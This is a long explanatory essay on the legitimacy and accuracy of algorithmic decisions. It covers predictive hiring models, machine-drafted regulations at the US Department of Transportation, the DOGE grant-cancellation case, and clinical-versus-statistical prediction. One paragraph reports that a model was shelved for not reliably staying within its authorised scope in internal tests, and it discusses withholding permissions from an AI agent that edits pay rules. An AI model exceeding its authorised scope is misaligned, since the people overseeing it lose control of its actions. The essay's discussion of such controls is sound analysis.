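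A good prediction also may not lead to a good decision. A decision about a person can change the outcome being predicted. A lender who charges a higher rate because a borrower looks risky makes it harder for that borrower to repay. Supporters of predictive optimisation sometimes compare it to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires only a forecast because carrying one has no effect on the weather. Wang and colleagues found no real decision about people that works like this. Even a perfect forecast can leave open what to do. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes how Austria's public employment service scored job seekers on their employment prospects. Women, older people and disabled people got lower scores, which reduced their access to support programmes. The service could have used the same scores to give them more support.

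These models are also not very accurate. Wang and colleagues cite AUC values between 0.68 and 0.81 for HireVue's models. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing would score 0.5. Applicants can also game a model, for example by stuffing a résumé with words from the job advert.

Another objection concerns fairness between groups. Suppose a score means the same thing in every group, so that about 70% of people who score 0.7 succeed in each. If the groups succeed at different rates overall and prediction is imperfect, the model cannot also wrongly accept the same share of unsuitable people in each group. Somebody has to choose which kind of equality to give up. The last of the seven objections is that letting people contest decisions properly would take up much of the time the system was supposed to save.

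In their 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues conclude from these problems that predictive optimisation is "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to justify each use instead of leaving critics to prove harm. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they restate their thesis as a claim that the problems cause predictive optimisation to "fail on its own terms".

The objections are serious, but some also apply to human recruiters, who use poor stand-ins for performance, learn only from the people they hired, and face applicants who have practised for the interview. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their heading on accuracy that social outcomes are hard to predict "with or without machine learning". They test whether a system meets its developer's claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. A supplier that promised only to do better than the client's recruiters would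 pass more easily, but they don't test that promise for the eight systems as a group.

Wang and colleagues rate the evidence as partial or circumstantial in more than half of the 56 combinations of system and objection. They attribute this largely to secretive developers and a lack of published research. The evidence that HireVue's target fails to match its goal is in this weaker category.

They accept that the burden on developers should be lighter for private firms than for governments, and lighter where people can try elsewhere, as job applicants usually can. One of their alternatives is a partial lottery, in which everyone who passes a minimum standard has an equal chance. This would suit an employer that can tell hopeless applicants from plausible ones but can't reliably rank the plausible ones, though the employer would still have to set the minimum.

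### What an explicit target exposes

Defenders of predictive optimisation can reply to much of this, with good reason, that people who write rules by hand make the same value judgements and hide them much better. The strongest evidence comes from American housing policy. Local housing authorities have fewer rent vouchers than applicants, so they decide who gets priority. *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* (Johnson and Zhang, 2022) describes the usual method. Officials pick the attributes that should count, use cutoffs to turn measures such as income into categories, and decide which categories go first.

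When officials choose priority groups manually, anyone can look up which groups have priority, but it is hard to find out why. Johnson and Zhang (2019), in *Manual Categories Versus Machine Learning in U.S. Social Policy*, call this a "transparency paradox". They found that housing authorities tend to rank veterans above households that spend more than 30% of their income on rent, although helping those households seems closer to the purpose of housing assistance. They suggest that groups with more political power may be able to secure priority for themselves. To use a predictive model, officials would first have to choose an outcome to predict, such as homelessness, and the model would then rank people by their risk of it. That could help people with substance dependence, who may be at high risk but whom officials tend to rank lower because of stigma.

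Johnson and Zhang also describe a drawback of hand-made categories that resembles the threshold problem. When only a few categories bring priority, officials demand a lot of proof to keep out people who don't belong in them. This also excludes people who do belong but lack the time or know-how to handle the paperwork, such as parents trying to get a school district to certify a child's disability. In effect, the officials have chosen a high L and a low M without writing either down. A model that uses existing administrative records might miss fewer of the people who belong.

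Most of this is an argument about what models could do, because Johnson and Zhang studied the existing rules and did not run a rival system. Officials may also have chosen those rules deliberately, perhaps because they believed that the country owes veterans a debt. Using a model that predicts homelessness instead would discard that reason even though no one had refuted it. Wang and colleagues also point out that officials could publish their reasons and test their rules without machine learning.

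Committees rarely state exactly what they are selecting for unless something forces them to. A hiring panel can agree on a candidate without anyone knowing that one member cares about sales and another about loyalty. A developer cannot train a model until somebody has named the outcome it should predict and, if that outcome combines several things, written down how much each one counts. This is an advantage, but a limited one, because the employer may never tell applicants what the weights are.

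Some researchers have tried to combine an explicit target with a rule that people can read. In *Community and data driven homelessness prevention*, a model estimates which service is most likely to keep each household from returning to the homelessness system within two years. The researchers then combine the predictions for groups that the community considers important, such as families, young people and people with health conditions, and turn the results into open rules about whom to serve first. People can therefore argue about both the target and the rule.

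### Does choosing the target keep the judgement human?

In every real case described here, people chose the target, but they did not necessarily decide which traits the model would favour. A manager who tells a recruiter to find people who will sell and stay also leaves the recruiter to work out what to look for. However, a recruiter who notices that people who live near the office stay longer can wonder whether it is fair to use this, and ask. A fitting procedure has no such step, so an employer who chooses "stays two years" as the target may adopt a preference for people who live nearby without anyone having decided on it.

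In the healthcare case, people chose cost as the algorithm's target, but there is no sign that anyone chose to make Black patients wait until they were sicker. When Obermeyer and colleagues showed the manufacturer their results, it repeated the analysis on its own data for nearly 3.7 million patients, found the same thing, and began working on a different target. The people who built the algorithm could judge its effects, but they did so only after the researchers pointed them out.

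Choosing the target is not enough. People could also check which details the fitted model relies on and whom it rejects, then change the target, the inputs or the threshold if they would not be willing to defend the result. Setting every weight by hand instead would throw away much of what the model learned. Checking and revising the small hiring model that adds 0.5 for each year of experience might take an afternoon. With a model of billions of fitted numbers, people would have to infer the rule from trial cases and would probably miss some of it.

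It also matters who chooses the target. According to Wang and colleagues, government agencies that buy automated systems often don't realise that they are handing policy decisions to the developer. An employer that buys a ready-made "fit" score may be in the same position, since it may not know what outcome the supplier trained the model to predict, or whose staff the training data came from. In that case the supplier's staff have chosen the target, and nobody at the employer has judged what makes a good salesperson.

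## Should a machine write an organisation's rules?

People do part of the work of making a rule when they choose a target, label past cases or set a threshold, sometimes without noticing. Organisations now also use machines to write rules in the ordinary sense, such as policies, regulations and rates of pay that affect staff and the public. Whether they should depends heavily on what the machine does.

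### Drafting, searching and adjusting

A machine may draft a rule that people then adopt. For example, the sales employer could ask a language model for a policy on expense claims, which its finance director could read and sign. A machine may also search for the rule that best meets a goal people have set, as a fitting procedure does when it finds the weights that best predict who will reach the sales quota. Or it may change a rule already in force without anyone adopting the new version.

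Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, lists drafting and searching among the ways US agencies could use AI. A language model could write the preamble that explains a regulation, and other machine learning tools could help set the regulation's content by finding patterns in large amounts of data.

Drafting a rule involves many decisions, even though it sounds like the most harmless use of a model. For example, a model might write that staff must claim expenses within 30 days. If the finance director never asked for a deadline and doesn't notice this one, the model has in effect set it.

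Platforms that hand out work through an app are the clearest case of rules that adjust themselves, but pay can also change under a fixed rule. For example, a delivery platform might add £1 to the fee whenever there are more than three waiting orders for each free rider. Pay would then change from minute to minute, but anyone at the company could read the rule that sets it.

Now suppose the system tries slightly different fees, records which offers riders accept, and updates itself every night to find the lowest fee at which 95% of orders still get delivered. Riders in one district accept £3.60 because there is little other work nearby, while riders elsewhere will not accept less than £4.20. The platform soon pays by district, so it has a rule that people with fewer alternatives earn less, even though nobody at the company adopted that rule.

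Ratings and access to work can change in the same way. If a platform suspends the lowest-rated 2% of its drivers each month, the pass mark rises whenever other drivers' ratings do, so a driver can lose work without doing anything differently. If the platform offers jobs first to the people its model expects to accept them, someone who turns down a few badly paid trips may be offered fewer trips of any kind.

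In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns and colleagues (2025) worked with drivers and union organisers to study 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers, before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which lets an algorithm vary fares and pay from trip to trip. Afterwards drivers earned less and waited longer for work, the gaps between their earnings grew, and Uber kept a larger share. Pay and the allocation of jobs also became harder to predict, so a driver who wanted to object would have had trouble saying what the rule was. The drivers were not a random sample, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as more drivers competing for trips, or show which of these effects Uber's managers intended.

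### Standing, reasons and pressure

One argument against letting machines make rules is that rules bind even people who think they are bad, so whoever makes them needs some authority to bind others. A legislature gets that authority from elections and a manager gets it, within limits, from the employment contract, but a language model has neither source of authority.

This objection is weak against machine drafting. The finance director's signature gives the expenses policy its force, just as a legislature's vote gives force to a bill that a junior lawyer wrote. The objection is stronger against the delivery platform's fees, because nobody with the authority to do so has approved the rule that riders are currently working under.

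Even if the platform's managers approved the method in advance, approving a method amounts to approving its results only if the person approving it could roughly foresee them. A legislature that ties pensions to inflation doesn't vote on each increase, but anyone who approves the formula can work out what pension will follow from a given rate of inflation. A manager who approves "find the lowest fee that gets the orders delivered" can't work out that riders in one district will end up on £3.60.

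Riders' acceptance of a platform's terms does little to show that the platform was entitled to impose them. A rider may tap "agree" on new terms because the rent is due. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) criticises writers on automated decisions for often confusing public acceptance with legitimacy, which concerns why those in control are entitled to decide.

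The philosopher John Danaher made the broadest version of the objection in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means rule by algorithm. He started from the political philosopher David Estlund's argument that people shouldn't rule just because they know better than others which policies are good. Danaher argued that algorithms create a similar temptation to hand over power. The better their results, the more tempting it is to leave public decisions to them, even if citizens can no longer follow the reasoning or take part. He thought a legitimate public procedure has to allow citizens to do both.

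Danaher considered two responses and was pessimistic about both. Keeping algorithms out would mean losing their better results. Helping people keep up with them, for instance by making the systems easier to interpret, might stop working as the systems became more complex. The main question is whether taking part in a decision has value even when it makes the outcome worse. Many people think it does in elections. Danaher was writing about public decisions, and the value of taking part is less obvious for an expenses policy, since the employer never promised its staff a vote on it.

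Rule-makers also have to give reasons. In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg points out that organisations with many cases divide the work between people who set goals, people who develop criteria and people who apply them. These people need explanations from each other as much as the applicant needs one from them. Suppose a machine learning model marks down applicants with a gap in their work history. A sales manager might know that most of the gaps came from one year when the local shops closed, but she can raise this only if someone can tell her that the model uses gaps.

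Strandburg concludes that a developer who can't explain a model's inner workings can still explain the choice of target, where the data came from and how the model performed in tests, and that these explanations serve many of the purposes for which people demand reasons. But using such a model makes it harder to predict how the criteria will treat unusual cases, and harder for data scientists and subject experts to understand each other.

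Strandburg, quoted in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, answers the common reply that people are black boxes too by arguing that institutions require reasons "precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to bias and error". Other people can test an official's stated reasons against the evidence, even though nobody expects those reasons to be a record of what the official was thinking. An organisation could publish reasons of this kind for a rule that a machine found, but it couldn't easily do so if the rule had changed again by the time anyone asked.

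Finally, a rule-maker has to be open to pressure to revise its rules. A manager has a reason to change a rule that drives staff away, but a model loses nothing when people resign, so complaints need to reach a person who can change the rule. US agencies publish proposed regulations for public comment and must respond to significant comments, and they have begun to use AI here too. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, which summarises a news report, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether a commenter supports or opposes a proposed rule, and the Department of Transportation uses AI to sort comments and detect their sentiment.

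Machines are well suited to sorting thousands of comments, but the results are hard to check. Jordan Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, notes that an agency may have to read the comments itself to tell whether a summary is complete. He suggests testing a model on past rulemakings, or checking its summaries against a sample of comments that staff have identified as important. If a summary omits an important objection, even open-minded officials may never see the argument that would have changed their minds.

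### Who fills the gaps in a rule?

Setting a rule and applying it often aren't separate jobs, although the view that people should set rules and machines should apply them assumes they are.

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron objects that programmers end up making policy. One of her examples is Colorado's benefits system, where programmers encoded more than 900 incorrect rules. One rule made caseworkers ask food stamp applicants whether they were beggars. If officials had proposed that question openly, they would have had to publish it and hear objections, but programmers added it to the code without either step.

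In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described the same shift on a larger scale in Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. Officials had once weighed each case themselves. Computers first guided them and later decided most cases without them. Much of the officials' discretion moved to the systems' designers, who chose what a legal phrase would mean for every future case. The older controls on official power focused on caseworkers and largely did not cover the designers.

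More careful programmers would have prevented some of Colorado's errors, but care can't remove the underlying problem that a rule's wording doesn't settle every case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this in *The Concept of Law* (1961) with a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but the meaning of "vehicle" doesn't determine whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of rules their open texture. Whoever decides about the toy car has to weigh quiet in the park against children's enjoyment, and in doing so makes a new part of the rule.

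Hart gave two reasons why rule-makers can't avoid such gaps. They can't foresee every combination of facts, and their aims are unsettled until an unexpected case forces them to choose. The people who banned vehicles to keep out cars had perhaps never considered how much noise from toys they would tolerate.

A machine could help with the ignorance of facts. The sales employer could ask a language model for 500 unusual cases that might arise under its draft expenses policy, and decide the difficult ones before adopting the policy. Ascher similarly recommends using models to look for weaknesses in an agency's proposals. But a longer list of cases doesn't settle the employer's aims. Somebody still has to decide whether the policy should cover a taxi home for a salesperson whose child has fallen ill.

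Language models also make it easier for vague rules to go unnoticed. An ordinary program can't run on "reasonable travel costs", so a programmer has to replace the phrase with something definite. The programmer may choose badly, but at least a person has to consider the question, and somebody can find the resulting line of code later. A language model will apply the phrase as it stands, approving one taxi and refusing another, and months can pass before anyone at the employer realises that there was a choice to make.

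One remedy is to have the model refer doubtful cases to a person, whose recorded answers then become part of the rule. This depends on the model identifying doubtful cases correctly. An employer could test that by mixing in cases it has already found hard and checking whether the model refers them.

### Could a machine's rules have authority?

The strongest philosophical case for machine-made rules comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose theory was not about machines. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, which he called the service conception, is that authorities are legitimate when they serve the people they direct. A directive has authority over someone if they would act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgement.

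Lorry drivers have good reason not to crash, but tired people are bad at judging how tired they are. Suppose a machine learning system tells drivers when to rest, and those who obey it have fewer accidents than those who trust their own sense of tiredness. Raz's test doesn't depend on whether instructions come from a person, so this result counts in favour of treating the system's instructions as binding.

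But the system has to help the drivers act on their own reasons. If the haulage company also tunes it to reduce late deliveries, some instructions will benefit the company but leave the drivers worse off, and those will fail the test. An instruction from the delivery platform to take a £3.60 job would probably fail too, because the platform designed the system to save itself money.

Raz added another condition, which *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) lists alongside the first as the independence condition. On some matters, it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. The members of a workers' cooperative might prefer to work out their own rota, even if software would produce a better one.

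People must also be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, describes this as being able to form reliable beliefs about its legitimacy. A machine can meet this condition without being easy to understand, since drivers could rely on its safety record. It is harder for a system that rewrites itself every night to meet the condition, because last year's record is for a version that no longer exists. Placani criticises the condition, though, so failing to meet it may be a weaker objection to a machine than it seems.

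So a machine could pass Raz's test within a narrow field, if it had a fixed rule, a good record and a goal that the people following it share. It is less clear how much this proves. Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, distinguishes a theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from a practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. A doctor who says a driver is exhausted is a theoretical authority, and so is the rest-break system when it reports that the driver's crash risk has doubled. The company could rely on the machine for that estimate and still decide for itself the threshold at which a driver must stop.

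Critics also doubt that Raz's test captures everything people mean by legitimacy. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that it doesn't identify the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate. A town that votes for a speed limit of 30 may be bound by the vote even if someone could use a model to show that 25 would have served everyone better. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) makes the related point that showing a decision is justified doesn't show that the right body made it by a proper procedure. These objections are convincing for public rules. They also suggest a solution, because an official with the standing to make rules can adopt one that a machine found. That rule may then have a good record and also come from someone entitled to make it.

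In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that existing American law allows agencies to use roughly this arrangement, provided that officials set the goal. Congress may give an agency rule-making power only if it also supplies a guiding principle, and critics might object that the agency can't pass that power on to a machine. Coglianese and Lehr reply that a machine learning system can't run until people have stated its objective precisely, so it gets clearer guidance than Congress usually gives an agency. They also compare the system to a measuring instrument that officials use to carry out their own decision.

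The argument suits the search for a rule that best meets a stated goal, but it depends on the goal being precise. That was a safe assumption in 2017, because the systems the argument covered needed a mathematical objective. A language model can produce a fluent draft from a one-sentence request, even if the goal is vague. For example, an official could ask one to "draft a rule that improves pipeline safety at reasonable cost" without saying how much cost is reasonable.

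### What human adoption has amounted to

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. The report drew on departmental records and interviews with six staff members. At a demonstration for more than 100 employees the previous December, a presenter said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a regulation. He typed in a topic, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of a proposed rule. One person there recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the rule itself. Another employee came away thinking that the staff's future job would be to proofread.

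The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft ready for White House review in 30 days. According to meeting notes, he said Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft, and that the department did not need a very good rule: "We want good enough." The department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule, then still unpublished. It is not known how carefully anyone reviewed that draft. Two of the administration's technology officials doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort, and one called it marketing.

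The department has since written an AI policy that requires a qualified and responsible employee to review and validate AI results used for a final action document (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). The policy is dated 26 August, but its effective date still reads "July XX". It is unclear whether the requirement covers a proposed rule, which comes earlier and sets the terms of the public debate. The policy also requires the department to destroy AI prompts and outputs after seven days unless staff move them into a proper record system. Ascher wants reviewers to see the prompts along with the draft, because a leading question can produce a one-sided answer. Anyone who challenges a rule months later would also want to see the prompts.

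Review also takes people, and the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff, including more than 100 lawyers. If one employee got a draft every 20 minutes, they would have 480 after a month of 20 eight-hour days. If a proper review took an expert two weeks, five experts could review only about ten drafts in that month. To adopt more rules than that, the department would have to skip proper review. Ascher concludes that the human capacity to review should limit how much an agency uses language models, and that it shouldn't use them at all where checking the output would take as much effort as doing the work. He works for a policy group, Governing for Impact, and has consistently criticised the administration's plans, but this argument doesn't depend on his politics.

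Public Citizen, a campaign group that also opposes the plans, describes a reported government tool called SweetREX. The tool could pick out regulations to remove, analyse the public comments and draft the final rule, and the agency would decide whether a human had to approve its work. An agency that skipped this approval would be very close to changing rules without any person adopting them.

A court case gives the best evidence of how adoption can go wrong, although it concerned grants rather than regulations. In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. Ascher's *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (2026) describes how two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) pasted grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning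 diversity, equity and inclusion. ChatGPT flagged a documentary about a massacre of Black Americans and a whaling museum that hoped to offer visitors an "inclusive" experience. According to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*, the staff never told ChatGPT how they defined DEI. The term is very open to interpretation, so this left the chatbot to decide what it covered.

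The government argued that ChatGPT's answers had merely provided context. The court rejected this because DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, which made the classifications "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) held that the cancellations violated the constitution. She also held that DOGE's staff had no power to make them, because Congress had given decisions about these grants to the endowment's chair. In this case, then, it was the people who lacked standing, and a careful manual review by the same two staff members would have had the same defect.

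The ruling usefully prevents an organisation from blaming its software, but an organisation can be legally responsible for a decision without having thought it through. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes how this can happen without anyone being careless. An analyst writes a sound assessment, an AI system summarises it, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves it. At each step a doubt or an assumption may drop out. The sales employer's analyst might warn that a new hiring rule was never tested on part-time staff, and the director who signs it might never hear of the warning. Hill offers a theory but no data, so how often this happens is an open question. An organisation can still guard against it with little effort by requiring that the analyst's warnings reach the person who signs.

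People can't adopt a self-adjusting rule in this way each time it changes, because it is meant to change quickly. They can adopt limits on it instead. The delivery platform's managers could decide that fees may move between £4 and £5, that the system may not set them by district, and that any other change needs a named person's approval. Riders would then have a rule they could read and someone to complain to, and the system could still adjust fees on a wet Friday night.

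Such limits work only if the system keeps to them. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A pricing model that can only output a number is easier to contain, because other software can reject any fee below £4. But a platform that let an AI agent edit its pay rules directly would need to withhold the permissions the agent could use to exceed its limits, rather than rely on telling it where to stop.

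## Do machines judge people more accurately and consistently?

Even when people write and adopt a rule, a person or a machine still has to apply it to each applicant. The best evidence for machine judgement concerns this step, and much of it is older than machine learning.

### Formulas against impressions

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of using the same information about a person. A psychologist can read a prisoner's file and form an overall impression of whether he will reoffend, or a clerk can put the facts from the file into a fixed formula, a method that psychologists now call mechanical combination. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both, and in almost all of them the formula predicted at least as well as the expert.

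William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies in a 2000 meta-analysis and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on how the researchers counted, the formula was clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the expert in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later preface in which Meehl says that the newer studies "tended overwhelmingly" to agree with the handful he had in 1954.

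Most of those studies were not about jobs. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues collected the 17 that were about work or education, which covered 25 separate samples of people. Each study compared predictions of the same outcome made by formula and by expert judgement. The researchers tried to exclude comparisons in which the formula used information the expert lacked, and in many cases the expert had more information than the formula. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means the prediction is useless and 1 means it is perfect.

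| Outcome | Formula | Expert's impression |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion and advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Students' grade averages | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic achievement | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Neither method is very accurate. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.44 means that the higher-scoring of two random applicants turns out to be the better worker about 65% of the time. With a correlation of 0.28 it's about 59%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. But small differences like this matter to an employer that hires often. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer taking 30% of its applicants would lose about a quarter of the benefit of its selection system by letting experts combine the information in their heads.

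The gap for job performance is probably smaller than these averages suggest. Of the nine samples behind them, the two with by far the largest gaps came from a single 1974 study and had only 91 and 35 people. In the other seven, the formula's lead ranged from 0.02 to 0.12. We can be much more confident that the formula has an advantage than we can be about its size, because the formula did better in 24 of the 25 samples. In the exception, teachers predicted the achievement of 38 students better than the formula did.

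### Why a formula can beat the expert behind it

These results may seem odd, because experts often supply the information that goes into the formula. In the Apgar score, for example, a midwife or doctor rates a newborn's heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and colour from 0 to 2, and the formula is just the sum of the five ratings. But according to Kuncel and colleagues, people are good at collecting information and worse at combining several pieces of it into one judgement.

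Suppose a recruiter for the sales employer scores the interview and the skills test out of 10 and believes they should count equally. Applicant A gets 8 for the interview and 5 for the test, and applicant B gets 5 and 9. By the recruiter's own standard, B is ahead by 14 points to 13. But A told a memorable story about a difficult customer, so the recruiter gives the interview more weight this time, and A gets the job. Next week the recruiter may give the test more weight instead.

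If these departures picked up something real about the applicants, they would improve the recruiter's predictions. Researchers can test this by calculating the average weights behind the recruiter's past decisions and applying those same weights to every applicant. This model of the recruiter keeps the recruiter's opinions about what matters but removes the changes from one applicant to the next. In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built such models of psychologists who diagnosed patients from personality tests, and the models tended to diagnose better than the psychologists did. Kuncel and colleagues report that later research consistently found the same thing, and that experts typically add little or no insight beyond such a model.

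This also explains why even crude formulas do well. As long as each weight has the right sign, changing its size does little harm. An employer without enough data to fit a model can therefore ask a few experts to set the weights, or simply add up the scores.

Meehl gave the standard example of when to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but somebody knows that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula. Rare facts like this are the best reason for discretion, but recruiters seem to think they have found one too often. An applicant's weak handshake or unusual hobby also feels like special knowledge, and recruiters who act on all such feelings lose more than they gain from the few that are right.

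Experts do better in some fields than in others. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded, from a limited number of studies, that formulas for diagnosing disease are rarely superior to doctors' judgement. Usually one missed fewer diagnoses but raised more false alarms than the other. A possible explanation is that intuition becomes reliable where the situation contains dependable clues and people get enough feedback to learn them. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed on this in a 2009 paper. A doctor may have a test result by the afternoon, but a recruiter may wait a year to find out whether a new salesperson is any good, and never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done.

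### Bias and noise

Two recruiters can also disagree about the same applicant. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the word "noise" for unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. They describe an insurance company whose executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%. When the company tested this, the typical difference was 55%.

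The book separates noise from bias, which in statistics means the average error, using the formula

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Suppose an applicant deserves a score of 70, and two interviewers give her 78 and 66. Their errors are +8 and −4. The average error is 2, which is the bias, and each error is 6 points from that average, which is the noise. The squared errors are 64 and 16, and their average is 40, which equals 2² + 6². The formula works for any number of interviewers because each error is the bias plus a deviation, and the deviations average to zero. Averaging the squared errors therefore leaves only the squared bias plus the average squared deviation, which is the noise squared.

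A model that gives this applicant 74 every time has a bias of 4 and no noise, so its mean squared error is 16. This is much lower than the interviewers' mean squared error, although the model is twice as biased. Squaring gives large errors more weight, but the model's average error is also smaller without squaring, at 4 points compared with 6.

An employer may still have a good reason to prefer the interviewers, depending on whom the bias affects. If the model adds 4 points to everybody, it doesn't change the ranking and does no harm. If it subtracts 4 points from people with a gap in their work history and scores everyone else correctly, it rejects every applicant with a gap whose correct score was less than 4 points above the threshold. Noisy interviewers would accept some of them, and a different employer might too, unless it used the same model.

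People can reduce noise without a machine. If several interviewers score an applicant separately and the employer averages their scores, noise² is divided by the number of interviewers, while the bias they share stays the same. With three interviewers like the ones above, the error is 4 + 36/3 = 16, the same as the model's. With four it is 13, which is lower than the model's. This depends on the interviewers not influencing each other, and using four interviewers takes four times as much work as using one.

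A steady bias is also easier to fix than noise. An employer that discovers its model's scores are always 4 points too high can subtract 4 from each. But it can only discover this if it can find out what the right scores were.

### What happened when employers tried it

Much of the evidence on formulas comes from small samples and old studies, but *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) uses data on nearly 266,000 hires at 15 firms that introduced the same online job test. The jobs were low-skilled service roles similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test covered personality, computer skills, reasoning and imagined situations at work, and an algorithm turned the answers into a green, yellow or red score. Managers saw the score but could hire whomever they liked.

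The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare locations that had it with those still without it. People hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer. The longer stays mattered to the firms because the median worker left after 99 days, including several weeks of paid training.

The researchers then looked at managers who overruled the test, for instance by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Those who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if the managers had noticed something the test had missed. They didn't seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for more productive workers either, because in the firms that recorded output per hour, more exceptions were not associated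 with higher output.

The study was not an experiment in which some managers were told to follow the test and others to ignore it. Hoffman and colleagues also could not see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would look like one who had overruled the test. A location that applicants avoid may also lose workers quickly. The researchers compared managers at the same location partly to reduce this problem. Even so, the result shows only that managers who frequently overruled the test did worse than those who overruled it less. It does not show whether the best number of exceptions is zero, and the researchers mention a cap on exceptions as one possibility.

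*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the largest recent experiment, which used about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The researchers worked with a recruitment company and randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI.

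Applicants in the AI group got a job offer in 9.73% of cases, compared with 8.70% in the human group, or about one more offer per hundred applicants. They were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to still be employed a month later. The recruiters had predicted the AI would do worse. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the extra hires were no less productive, and attribute the gains to more consistent interviews. When recruiters ask different questions, the differences in what they learn come partly from the recruiters rather than the applicants.

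In the experiment described in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, human recruiters made every hiring decision in all three groups. The machine only collected the information, so the results don't show that it picked better workers, as the headline might suggest. This division of work is close to the opposite of what Kuncel and colleagues would recommend, since they found people good at collecting information and poor at combining it. The experiment therefore supports using machines for interviews, but deciding who should choose afterwards requires other evidence.

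Some of the extra offers may also reflect how recruiters react to an interview they didn't conduct. They gave higher marks to applicants the AI had interviewed, but relied less on those marks and more on a separate language test. If they had merely become more lenient, the extra hires should have been worse. Yet among people who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6% more likely to be employed after a month. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, warns that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one kind of job. Jabarian discloses that he took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company after the study ended.

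### The people who were turned away

Comparing a model's choices with a recruiter's is hard because an employer sees how well people perform only if it hires them. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. Suppose the sales employer tests a model on last year's applications, and the model picks 40 people whom the recruiters rejected. Nobody knows how much those 40 would have sold. The employer could assume that they would have done as well as hires with similar CVs, but the recruiters may have rejected them because of something in the interview that nobody recorded.

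In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail decisions in New York City. Judges there decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and are meant to consider the risk that the defendant won't come back to court. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back. The researchers could partly solve this problem because some judges are more lenient than others, and the courts assign cases to them roughly at random.

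In an invented example, a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 80, of whom 16 miss their court date. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 miss theirs. The researchers can have the model pick the 10 people it rates as riskiest from the lenient judge's 80. If 7 of those 10 missed court, jailing all 10 would have left 70 people free, of whom 9 missed court. That is 3 fewer than under the strict judge, with the same number of people in jail, and the calculation uses only observed outcomes.

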